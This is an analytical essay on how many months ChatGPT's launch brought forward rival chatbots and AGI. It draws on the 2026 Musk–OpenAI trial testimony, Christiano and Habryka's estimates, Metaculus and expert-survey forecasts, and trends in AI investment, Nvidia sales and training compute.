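Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Helen Toner, a former director, testified by video that the board of OpenAI's governing nonprofit had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She said she was used to the board not being informed about things.

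Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports similar testimony from Shivon Zilis, another former director, who said the board "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". If Toner is right about how the directors found out, they must have voiced this concern after the release.

Toner and Zilis both had reasons to be hard on Altman. Toner was among the directors who dismissed him in 2023. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with Musk, who runs a competing AI business and was asking for $150 billion in damages. Still, their accounts agree on a simple point of fact and fit what employees told Hao about staff who did not realise that the chatbot had launched.

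The testimony makes the two-week scramble more believable, but executives may also have said nothing to the board because they thought they were releasing a minor research preview. The testimony helps little with the counterfactual date. Zilis described an objection to the board not being told, not to the chatbot itself. If Altman had asked, the directors might have wanted a few weeks for questions, or they might have approved the release without delay, since nobody involved expected more than 100,000 users.

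### Turning the accounts into months

| Company | Likely next step without the launch | Months after 30 November 2022 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Assistant released with GPT-4 | 3.5 | Four unnamed people, in Reuters |
| OpenAI | The same assistant, opened in stages | Up to 8.5 | How OpenAI released DALL-E 2 |
| Google | Public chatbot based on LaMDA | "A few" | Pichai, in NDTV |
| Google | The same, with no emergency | Probably 12 or more | Bard's pace, and Google's reasons for caution |
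| Anthropic | Claude, after another company had gone first | No date of its own | Amodei, in The Singju Post |
| Microsoft | Bing chatbot | A little over 2, if the February date had held | Inference from earlier tests of Sydney |

The row about staged release is included because OpenAI did not open GPT-3 or DALL-E 2 to everyone on the first day. DALL-E 2 took five months to open fully. An assistant that began a limited release in March 2023 and followed DALL-E 2's schedule would have opened to everyone in about August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. People would have heard about it before then, as pictures from DALL-E 2 spread before it opened to everyone.

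Microsoft's date would give the lowest estimate of how much earlier chatbots appeared because of ChatGPT. The company had already been testing Sydney before ChatGPT came out. But it released the Bing version in February 2023 in such a raw state, and so soon after its new deal with OpenAI, that the timing looks more like a response to ChatGPT than an existing plan.

Many companies were close to launching a chatbot, but they did not decide independently. If they had, one of them would have been bound to launch soon, and the awakening needed only one success. Anthropic was waiting for another company to move first, Google had strong reasons to let another company take the first criticism, and Microsoft depended on OpenAI for its best models. According to Reuters, OpenAI was moving at an easy pace until it mistook Anthropic's intentions. The likely date of a first launch therefore depends almost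 entirely on when OpenAI would have opened a chatbot to the public if it had not hurried.

A reasonable estimate is that, without ChatGPT, a rival chatbot would have appeared 3.5 to 8.5 months after ChatGPT's actual release. The gap could have been longer if OpenAI had sold GPT-4 only to developers and other companies had kept waiting. As a guess, March 2023 has a 55% chance, August 2023 has a 35% chance, and a gap of 18 months has a 10% chance. The most likely gap is then 3.5 months, but the average is 0.55 × 3.5 + 0.35 × 8.5 + 0.10 × 18, or about 6.7 months, and the 18-month case accounts for more than a quarter of it. Raising the chance of an 18-month gap to 25%, and lowering March's to 40%, brings the average to nearly nine months.

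### Hindsight and self-interest

Hindsight has probably made the remembered gaps too short. Everyone who gave a date knew by then that chatbots had become the most successful consumer product in years, which hardly anybody expected in 2022. Officials who float a March launch for a product they consider minor will let the date slip if an engineer is busy or a test goes badly, and three and a half years later they may remember March as the plan. Schulman's recollection that people forgot about chat once they saw GPT-4 also suggests it was a low priority, and he was probably closer to the work than an unnamed official would have been.

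The witnesses have different interests in how long the gap appears. A short gap suits Pichai, who had to explain to business customers how Google lost a lead that its own researchers had built. For Amodei, the story of restraint is part of Anthropic's case for itself. He told it to Kamath in response to a suggestion that people distrust companies that claim to do good, and asked that Anthropic be judged by its actions. By November 2026 Anthropic was pricing its shares for the stock market at $83 each, and Singh reports that the founders had told investors they were prepared to make the same decision again. That would give him a reason to overstate how many months the world gained, although his claim is modest and he volunteers the downside.

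The motives of Reuters' four sources are unknown. A person loyal to Altman might stress the Anthropic rumour because it spreads the blame for the race, and a person who thinks him reckless might stress it because it makes him look jumpy. Either version would include the rumour and the two-week deadline. The March option is an incidental detail in a story about a feud, so the sources had little to gain by inventing it, which is mildly reassuring.

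The same estimate of how long after ChatGPT a rival chatbot would have appeared must be used to judge both ChatGPT's boost to safety research and its acceleration of AI timelines, even if ChatGPT brought dangerous AI forward by fewer months than that.

### Whether GPT-4 would have done the same

Christiano's guess that GPT-4 would have gotten people's attention even without ChatGPT depends partly on what OpenAI would have charged for it. When GPT-4 came out, OpenAI sold chat access through a $20-a-month subscription and put developers on a waiting list. At that price, and without a free ChatGPT beforehand to create demand, GPT-4's release would have been a much smaller event than ChatGPT's in November 2022. OpenAI could have offered a free version running on GPT-3.5, roughly as it had been doing since November, but only if it thought a free version was worth the computing bill, and it learned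 that from ChatGPT's surprise success.

However, GPT-4 was a far better model than GPT-3.5, and a first encounter with it would have been more startling. It also worried specialists in a way that GPT-3.5 had not. An open letter published in March 2023 and signed by thousands of people asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Some of them would have signed even without ChatGPT, because researchers and policy staff would have tried GPT-4 whether or not the general public had.

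The awakening's *A* therefore differs between groups. For the general public, three to nine months seems right, with the upper half of that range a little more likely than the companies' own accounts suggest. Governments acted later, after GPT-4's release. Delaying everything by the three and a half months between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 would put Altman's Senate hearing in late August 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit in February 2024. But officials might well have reacted faster if their first shock had come from a stronger model, so ChatGPT may have sped up their response by only a month or two.

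Defenders of ChatGPT's launch value it for alerting the public while models were still too weak to do anything catastrophic. Most of that safety margin would have remained if GPT-4 had alerted the public instead, since it was also too weak. The margin would have shrunk seriously only in the unlikely case that several more generations of models were trained in private while the public still thought of AI as a tool for writing advertising copy.

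## Estimates of how far the launch shortened AI timelines

The launch probably brought a popular chatbot forward by 3.5 to 8.5 months. *T*, the number of months by which the launch will make dangerous AI come earlier, could be much smaller. The only direct estimates of *T* are rough calculations published in early 2023, which range from one week to about four months. Forecasts of AGI moved by years at around the same time, but a forecast can change without the arrival date changing, so those shifts don't measure *T*.

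### How Christiano and Habryka got to weeks

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, on top of whatever GPT-3 had caused, because it set Google and Microsoft racing and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano thought the figure was far too high, because other products accounted for much of OpenAI's valuation and something else would soon have drawn investors' attention anyway. Christiano thought it made more sense to ask how many dollars the launch had moved forward in time, and how far.

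When Christiano asked how much money was going into AI altogether, Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion of it in new companies and the rest inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He thought investment could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of that variation depended on how well products did. Product performance would then account for between $50 billion (0.5 × 0.5 × $200 billion) and $125 billion of investment. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that, which Habryka found reasonable for by far the most successful AI product to date.

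Christiano was willing to grant that the launch raised total investment by only 2% to 5%. He guessed that a rise of that size might bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted for a single year. Allowing for the launch's other effects, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

Christiano did not show his calculation, but a simple model gives a similar result. If investment doubles every year, a permanent 2% rise brings it forward by about a week and a half, because log₂(1.02) is 0.029 of a year. A 5% rise brings it forward by 3.7 weeks. Money is only one input to AI progress, and if half of the gain is lost because researchers and ideas don't scale with investment, the range falls to 0.7 to 1.8 weeks. The shift is larger if investment grows more slowly. At 50% a year, it is 2.5 weeks for a 2% rise and 6.3 weeks for a 5% rise,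 before any discount for other inputs.

A survey provides another way to estimate how much extra funding speeds up AI progress. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research project AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with half the funding. The median answer was 35% less. If progress varies as a power of funding, the exponent is about 0.62, since 0.5 to the power 0.62 is 0.65. On that curve, 2% more funding produces 1.2% more progress, and 5% more produces 3.1%. A funding increase lasting one year would then shorten timelines by 0.6 to 1.6 weeks, which is near Christiano's figure for a single year. An increase lasting ten years would shorten them by 6 to 16 weeks.

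Applying an answer about halving a budget to a 2% change is a stretch. Still, the calculation suggests that how far the launch shortened timelines depends heavily on whether it raised investment permanently or only brought forward a rise that was coming anyway.

Habryka had other reasons for wanting a larger number than Christiano's. Habryka expected a good part of the $10 billion to go directly to AGI research, and so multiplied its effect by 3 to 5. This relied on an older guess, which Habryka called random, that a dollar spent on AI applications brings AGI closer by only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. If 10% of ordinary AI spending goes to AGI research, the average dollar has 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 times the effect of a dollar spent on AGI research. For the money ChatGPT attracted to have three to five times the effect of ordinary AI spending, between 52% and 94% of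 it must have gone to AGI research. That is believable for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, but much less so for investment in start-ups that built chat interfaces on other companies' models.

Multiplying one to two weeks by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka got 8 to 16 weeks by adding a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to racing, and some further investment that the first $10 billion would attract. Those additions must add five or six weeks. A 10% chance of bringing AGI forward by a year would add that much, so about half of Habryka's estimate rests on a guess about an unlikely event.

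Habryka later raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after reading the Reuters story about its record user growth. If the same increase applies to timelines, ChatGPT shortened them by 12 to 24 weeks. But UBS, the bank behind the story's figures, seems to have counted website visitors, so Habryka's increase had a weak basis.

### Dividing by a different total

Habryka's figure of $200 billion to $500 billion was a guess, but it can be partly checked against later totals. Stanford University's 2024 AI Index put worldwide corporate investment in AI, including mergers and share offerings, at about $189 billion in 2023. Private investment in AI companies was about $96 billion, close to Habryka's $100 billion for new companies. About $25 billion of that private investment went to generative AI. These figures exclude what Google and Microsoft spent on their own staff and chips.

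The best check on internal spending is a commenter's arithmetic from the same exchange. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, paid an average salary of $300,000 and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI. These companies employed 100,000 to 200,000 people in total. The commenter thought $50 billion across all four was more likely, but admitted that the equipment ratio might be far too low.

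Christiano's upper figures, two weeks for a 5% rise, give a rough exchange rate for seeing how the result moves:

| Total for 2023 | ChatGPT's $10 billion as a share | Weeks at Christiano's rate |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion (Habryka, high) | 2% | 0.8 |
| $200 billion (Habryka, low) | 5% | 2 |
| $189 billion (all corporate investment) | 5% | 2 |
| About $146 billion (private investment plus the commenter's $50 billion) | 7% | 2.7 |
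| $96 billion (private investment) | 10% | 4 |
| $25 billion (generative AI only) | 40% | 16 |

The most complete of these totals, $146 billion, gives a result less than a week from Habryka's low guess. Only the narrow totals change the result much. But they already exclude spending that has little to do with AGI, which Habryka's multiplier of 3 to 5 was meant to correct for, so dividing by $25 billion and then multiplying by 4 makes the same correction twice. Using either a narrow total or the multiplier, but not both, gives fairly similar results.

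Another AI Index finding supports Habryka's argument. Total corporate investment in AI fell by about a fifth between 2022 and 2023, while investment in generative AI grew several times over. Investors therefore seem to have moved money within AI as well as adding to it. A calculation based on total investment would miss this shift, though ChatGPT may well have caused much of it. However, the $10 billion is still Habryka's guess, and there is no published total to check it against.

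### Whether a product N months early means AGI N months early

Another way to estimate *T* is to look at the product instead of the money. In a 2023 forum discussion about whether a careful AI company does more good than harm, one commenter claimed that Anthropic's existence alone had brought AGI three to five months closer over the previous nine months. The commenter attributed most of this to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI had probably released earlier because it had a competitor. The commenter argued that OpenAI could have stayed longer at each level without Anthropic, since Google had not been a serious rival in that period.

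Three years later, Reuters' sources gave this claim some support, saying that a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot had set off OpenAI's two-week scramble. Their account bears only on the claim's first half. The strategy's author objected to the second half, calling it a big leap from a product arriving N months early to transformative AI arriving N months early. Other technologies would hardly have matured a year sooner if one product had arrived a year sooner.

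The commenter replied that N was a lower bound. An earlier chatbot brings earlier investment, chip demand and recruits, and eventually AI that speeds up AI research, so the head start should compound.

Compounding alone doesn't produce that result, though. Suppose the launch moved the whole field to where it would otherwise have been three months later, and that everything then grew as it would have anyway, including AI's contribution to research. The field would reach every later point, including AGI, three months early, however steep the growth. The strategist made much the same point, writing that the investors and recruits would almost inevitably have turned up at some point before transformative AI, so attracting them all three months earlier could not save more than three months. The launch could have saved more only if it made the field grow faster from then on than it would have after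 a later launch, perhaps through a fiercer race.

There are also good reasons to expect a shortening of less than N. The strategist assumed that OpenAI would have released GPT-4 on the same date without ChatGPT. Research and scaling would have continued in the meantime, mostly at companies that already had enough money to work at close to full speed for a few months. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and could have earned just as much. The launch's effect then depends on how investment works. If hype takes time to turn into money and staff, starting it earlier matters a lot. If investors respond to the quality of the best visible system, ChatGPT's date hardly matters once GPT-4 is out. The strategist thought the answer lay somewhere in between.

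The time a rival would have taken to release a similar chatbot provides a check on the estimates in weeks. If a rival would have appeared 3.5 months (about 15 weeks) after ChatGPT, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks implies that 7% to 26% of ChatGPT's head start carries through to AGI. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks implies 53% to 105%, and the upper end requires a race that kept getting faster. With the average gap of 6.7 months (29 weeks), the ranges are 3% to 14% for Christiano and 28% to 55% for Habryka.

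Habryka's upper range looks too high unless the next chatbot was a long way off. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before the launch, and the laboratories closest to AGI were short of chips and good researchers as well as money. Christiano's lowest figures seem too low because they leave little room for the effect of Google's reorganisation. A reasonable central guess is that the launch shortened timelines by a month or two. The general public noticed AI three to nine months early, so it still gained warning time, but governments may have noticed only a month or two early, which would leave them with roughly no gain.

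The commenter's estimate of three to five months for Anthropic overlaps with the estimate of weeks for ChatGPT, so the two should not be added. If OpenAI launched early because of a rumour about Claude, the same early launch can be attributed to both OpenAI's decision and Anthropic's existence.

If 1,000 people were doing safety work in the final year before AGI, each week of acceleration would remove about 19 person-years of that work. At Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks, the loss would be 19 to 77 person-years, and at Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks, it would be about 150 to 310. Christiano suspected that new people entering the field mattered more than the lost weeks. Habryka was most worried about having Microsoft and Google in the race, because both companies seemed less careful than the existing laboratories.

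### The dates on Metaculus

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who takes part, suggest a far larger shift. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) wrote that the Metaculus forecast for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, had moved in a year from around 2043 to 2031, leaving alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander blamed OpenAI's research and spending in general, not just ChatGPT, and said the change seemed "kind of like an over-update".

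Alexander gave only those two dates, with no readings in between, and did not explain how they were derived. Metaculus has asked forecasters how many months will separate weak AGI from superintelligence, so a date for superintelligence depends on which AGI forecast the months are added to. In 2026 the site's median forecast for weak AGI was September 2027 and its median gap was 28 months, which puts superintelligence at the start of 2030. But its forecasters did not expect the harder kind of AGI until November 2030, some months after that implied date. A commenter had noticed a similar inconsistency in 2023.

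The two AGI questions have a much better record. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the easier one, often called weak AGI, requires a single system to do a handful of tasks that a typical college graduate could manage, such as the maths part of the SAT and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder one also requires it to pass a two-hour test against a judge trying to identify it as an AI, and to be able to assemble a car.

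Several sources recorded the medians at the time. Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) noted a sudden fall in the median for the easier question in April 2022, and the blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) tracked that median from then until nine days after ChatGPT's launch. The research group Epoch AI recorded the median for the harder question in October 2022 for a review of forecasts. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* recorded both medians for 31 October, a month before the launch.

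| Date of reading | Easier question | Harder question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | | Commenter on Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | Commenter on Leong |
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | Leong |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
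| 11 October 2022 | | 2039 | Epoch AI |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
| Spring 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

On the easier question, the forecast date moved by almost 17 years between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, but about 14 of those years came before ChatGPT launched. Between the end of October and 9 December 2022, the date moved by 14 months at most. The blogger tracking it concluded that if ChatGPT had moved the date, it was "not by much."

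The forecast date for the harder milestone moved about 26 years earlier, and roughly two thirds of that change (17 years) came before ChatGPT's launch. The share may be closer to half, because *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023), written in November 2022, put the drop in spring 2022 at about a decade.

Alexander's comparison starts late in this series, after most of the fall had happened. Its other figure for "last year", human-like AI in 2040, matches the harder question's median in October and November 2022. If the 2043 date for superintelligence comes from the same weeks, the whole twelve-year change came after them, but so did Bing's chatbot and much other news. Just after GPT-4's release, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong 2023) put the harder date about ten years away, roughly seven years earlier than the autumn forecast.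 ChatGPT could account for at most those seven years, and GPT-4 must account for part of them.

Something other than ChatGPT clearly caused the fall in the spring of 2022. Leong attributed it to several new research papers. Commenters on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* disagreed about when the forecast date for the harder version of AGI began to fall. One placed the start around December 2021, before the best-known papers of 2022 came out, and another thought the data were too noisy to pick a month.

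The number of people answering the easier question also rose, from 284 to 354 in the month before Leong's 2022 post. A commenter asked whether the regular forecasters had changed their minds or newcomers with shorter timelines had joined. Either would lower the median, and ChatGPT's launch, which sent millions of people to read about AI, could also have brought in newcomers.

Forecasters with proven records shortened their timelines less, or for reasons other than the launch. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting team, met on 21 January 2023 and gave an average median of 2041 for AGI. The team had previously put the chance of AGI by late 2042 at only 32%. It attributed the change to having had more time to think, relying less on historical base rates, and using current systems, and it also mentioned news of Microsoft's talks with OpenAI. Only the talks, and perhaps some of the team's use of current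 systems, have much to do with the launch.

Hadshar studied a 2022 tournament whose skilled forecasters gave a median of 2060 for a system about as capable as the Metaculus questions require. In a survey after the tournament, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, the same forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. ChatGPT came out during the survey, but the difference in wording affected their answers far more than any alarm the launch caused.

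### The expert surveys of 2022 and 2023

In 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded between 12 June and 3 August. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2059, which AI Impacts later reported as 2060.

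The date in 2016 was almost the same, 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported 2060 from a late-2019 survey that worded the question differently. In a small group that had also answered the 2016 survey, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers from a wider range of conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the date for a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027.

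Expert forecasts barely moved for six years and then jumped within fifteen months. The surveys can't show that ChatGPT caused the jump, because GPT-4 and several rivals also came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Metaculus forecasters had already shortened their timelines in the spring of 2022, before the 2022 survey opened. Researchers may have been reacting late to news that those forecasters had already taken into account. The larger sample makes the 2023 average more reliable, but it doesn't mean that researchers agreed with one another more.

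The jump was also small compared with the effect of wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 69 years later, at 2116. Everything that happened between the two surveys moved the date by 13 years.

The researchers did not become more worried as their timelines shortened. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the median was still 5% among the 2,704 people who answered in 2023, while the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9%. This does not fit well with the idea that ChatGPT made machine learning researchers more aware of the danger, although the wider sample may account for part of the fall.

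### New information or a new arrival date

A forecast of when AGI will arrive can change by years without any change in the actual arrival date. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be easy and arrive in 2035 or to be hard and arrive in 2065. The average date is 2050. After seeing ChatGPT, the forecaster raises the probability that AGI is easy to 80%, and the average becomes 0.8 × 2035 + 0.2 × 2065 = 2041, nine years earlier. If the launch also brought both possible dates forward by a month, the forecast would move by nine years and one month, but only the month would count toward *T*.

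Some evidence suggests that much of the movement in forecasts came from people learning what AI could already do. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but language models could already do a fair amount of it, so some of the shift in 2023 corrected that mistake. This would also explain why people who had followed language models closely moved less. In the weeks after the launch, one forum commenter wrote that it hadn't changed their timeline number much, since they had seen other language models, but that short timelines now felt much more real.

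The trend in forecasts is no better a guide to when AGI will arrive. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* fitted a line to several years of medians for the harder question, which were falling by 5.5 years per year. If that trend had continued, the median forecast would have matched the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onwards gave 31 October 2023. Both dates passed, and Metaculus still expected the harder milestone to be years away.

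Estimating *T* requires two forecast dates for AGI, one for the actual world and one for a world in which OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Christiano and Habryka each gave such a pair in effect, and the dates in each pair are weeks apart. A Metaculus median gives only the first date. Its fall over those months would be an upper limit on *T* if one could assume that everything else people learned in that time pointed towards earlier AGI, but that limit is several years, too high to help choose between one week and sixteen.

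Later forecasts suggest that some of the movement in early 2023 was an overreaction, as Alexander suspected. The forecast date for the easier milestone has slipped from January 2026 to September 2027. The date for the harder one was 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, two years later than forecasters had expected just after GPT-4. It fell to November 2030 later that year.

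## Spending, computing power and company conduct after the launch

Christiano and Habryka were writing only a few months after the launch, so they had to guess how much money would follow it. Four years of company accounts and chip sales now show what happened. If ChatGPT changed the course of capabilities work, the trends in these figures should change at the end of 2022 or soon afterwards. Several do change in 2023, but those most closely tied to building stronger models hardly do.

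### Investment in AI companies

Investors were cutting back on AI when ChatGPT came out. Stanford's AI Index found that private investment in AI companies fell by about a quarter in 2022, while interest rates were rising and technology shares were falling. Total corporate investment in AI also fell in 2023, then recovered to about $252 billion in 2024. The total alone shows no boost from ChatGPT in its first year.

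Generative AI is the exception. On PitchBook's count, venture capital in the field grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2020 and 2022, and at that pace it would have reached roughly $5 billion in 2023. The figure for 2023 in Stanford's AI Index is about $25 billion. PitchBook and Stanford define the field differently, so the fivefold gap is rough, but it is too large to be explained by definitions alone. Growth then slowed to about 20% in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, twice what investors put into all generative AI companies in 2023.

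Of all the series, this one changes at the time that best fits ChatGPT's launch. Even here, GPT-4 makes it harder to attribute the change to ChatGPT. Microsoft was already building an early version of GPT-4 into Bing when it agreed to invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI, and it may have been paying for that model as much as for ChatGPT.

### Capital spending and Nvidia's sales

Most of the money for computing power comes from outside investment rounds. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta pay for data centres and chips out of their own profits and report this as capital spending. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies buy, reports its data-centre revenue separately. The table compares capital spending and Nvidia's data-centre revenue with what they would have been if they had kept growing at their average rates before the launch (28% and 71% a year, respectively). Amounts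 are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Capital spending | At its 2020–22 pace | Nvidia data-centre revenue | At its 2019–22 pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | | 3.0 | |
| 2020 | 97 | | 6.7 | |
| 2021 | 131 | | 10.6 | |
| 2022 | 159 | | 15.0 | |
| 2023 | 154 | 204 | 47.5 | 26 |
| 2024 | 241 | 261 | 115.2 | 44 |
| 2025 | 416 | 334 | 193.7 | 75 |
| 2026 | 777 (forecast) | 427 | 107.6 in one quarter | 129 |

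The spending figures come from *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart by the investment manager Vanguard. The yearly Nvidia figures come from *NVIDIA Corp (NVDA)* (2026), a YCharts financial data page. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its row for 2022 covers the year ending in January 2023.

Capital spending fell in the first year after ChatGPT. It was $50 billion below its earlier pace in 2023, still below it in 2024, and above it only in 2025. That pace is a high bar because it includes the pandemic boom in cloud computing, which was bound to fade. Even so, if the launch had made the big companies spend more right away, spending would not have dipped.

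The companies' spending did not move together. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly review by a blogger who has tracked this spending for a decade, found that Microsoft spent 45% more in 2023. Amazon's cloud business and Meta both cut their spending that year, while Google's stayed roughly flat, then jumped 63% in 2024. Google took more than a year after its "code red" to start building noticeably faster, even though it already had data centres worldwide and an experienced purchasing department.

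The rise from 2024 could well be a delayed response to the launch. But it could just as well be a delayed response to GPT-4 or to what the companies learned about demand during 2023, because a longer lag leaves more events that could have caused it.

Published growth rates depend heavily on the starting date. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* adds Oracle to the other four companies and finds growth of about 70% a year. According to Epoch AI's notes on the method, its curve starts in the second quarter of 2023, near the bottom of the dip, which makes the growth look steeper. Vanguard's series grew about 38% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 28% before the launch. That is still an acceleration, but a much smaller one than Epoch's figure suggests, at least until 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), spending in the first quarter of 2026 was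 $156.1 billion, within about $1 billion of Epoch's projection, and the same curve gives $770 billion for the whole year.

John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group told CIO Dive that growth in spending had been particularly strong "since ChatGPT was launched". That is true of the whole period, but in 2023 the four largest spenders together spent slightly less than in 2022. Not all of the spending was for AI. The companies don't disclose AI's share, and Amazon's total includes warehouses and lorries.

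Nvidia's sales rose much sooner. Its data-centre revenue was $3.62 billion in the quarter that included the launch, down 6% on the quarter before, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA releases fourth quarter and fiscal year 2023 financial results*. It rose to $4.28 billion the next quarter. In May 2023, Nvidia (2023) forecast that its total revenue would rise from $7.2 billion to $11 billion in one quarter, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was raising supply to meet "surging demand". Nvidia attributed the surge to generative AI and large language models, according to CRN's *Nvidia Stock Surges As Generative AI Frenzy Boosts Sales*. Nvidia (2024) reported data-centre revenue of $18.4 billion for the quarter to January 2024, up 409% in a year.

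Nvidia's yearly revenue from data centres rose by more than $32 billion while its biggest customers' capital spending fell by $5 billion. Those customers must have taken money from other projects, or Nvidia must have sold a great deal to other buyers, and probably both happened. Platformonomics describes Meta's cut as a shift towards AI, and a company can double its order for AI chips while cancelling ordinary servers and buildings still being planned.

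PC Gamer's *Nvidia reports a truly astonishing $193.7 billion in annual data center revenue* quotes Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, as saying that the data-centre business had grown nearly 13-fold "since the emergence of ChatGPT". Annual revenue did rise 12.9-fold, from $15 billion to $194 billion. But Nvidia's earlier pace would have produced a fivefold rise over the same three years, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 that needs a new explanation. Higher prices account for some of it. Nvidia's gross margin was 63.3% in the launch quarter, and in May 2023 it forecast a quarterly margin of 68.6%, so customers were getting a little less for each dollar they spent.

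Nvidia's data centre sales have not fallen back. The company reported data centre revenue of $75.2 billion for the quarter to April 2026 and $107.6 billion for the quarter to October. Together, those two quarters exceed what the old pace would have produced in the whole year.

### The computing power of the chips sold

Dollars are a poor measure of computing power because chips keep improving. Epoch AI therefore converts several chipmakers' sales into equivalents of one model, Nvidia's H100, and adds them up. According to its figures, dated October 2026, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI says the 2023 surge followed the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and was led by the H100.

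It is hard to read this as a break at the launch because Epoch has very little data from before it. Its records of who owns the chips begin in early 2022, and those for Google's own chips begin only in 2023. Most of the sales figures are also estimates with significant uncertainty because chipmakers rarely publish how many chips they have sold, as You, Somala and Edelman (2025) acknowledge in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*.

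An earlier version of the same analysis, Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, found no surge and gave a single growth rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two findings are compatible, because growth of sixfold, then 2.5-fold, then 2.5-fold again multiplies to 37.5 over three years, an average of about 3.3-fold a year. One line fitted through the whole period hides the burst and the slower trend after it, which appear when each part is fitted separately.

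The burst in computing power came mostly from higher spending. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 5.1-fold over the four quarters in which computing power sold rose about sixfold, so better value for money accounts for a factor of only about 1.2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) likewise finds that performance per dollar was nearly flat from 2023 until the middle of 2024. The H100 mattered mainly because buyers could order it in bulk and Nvidia could get more of them made.

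By a rough estimate, the 2023 surge put chip supply nearly a year ahead of where it would have been if the computing power sold had grown 2.5-fold that year, as it did in later years. Computing power sold actually grew sixfold, which is 2.4 times as much, and at 2.5-fold a year that extra growth would take about eleven and a half months. The estimate includes every cause of the surge, including GPT-4. It would be smaller if chip sales had been growing faster than 2.5-fold a year before the launch, but nobody has good data on that.

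### Training runs and model ability

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, and its level in the largest training runs is the best available measure of how hard companies are pushing the frontier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. For frontier language models, Epoch finds fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. ChatGPT launched in the middle of that second period, and the long-run growth rate is about the same before and after the launch.

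A steady line is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the data are noisy. If growth was 4.5-fold a year before the launch and 5.5-fold after it, few people would notice the change on a chart. Yet after four years the largest runs would be 2.2 times bigger than otherwise, which is about six months' progress at fivefold growth. The central guess for *T* is a month or two, so the training record can't confirm it or rule it out. The record does count against the idea that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by years.

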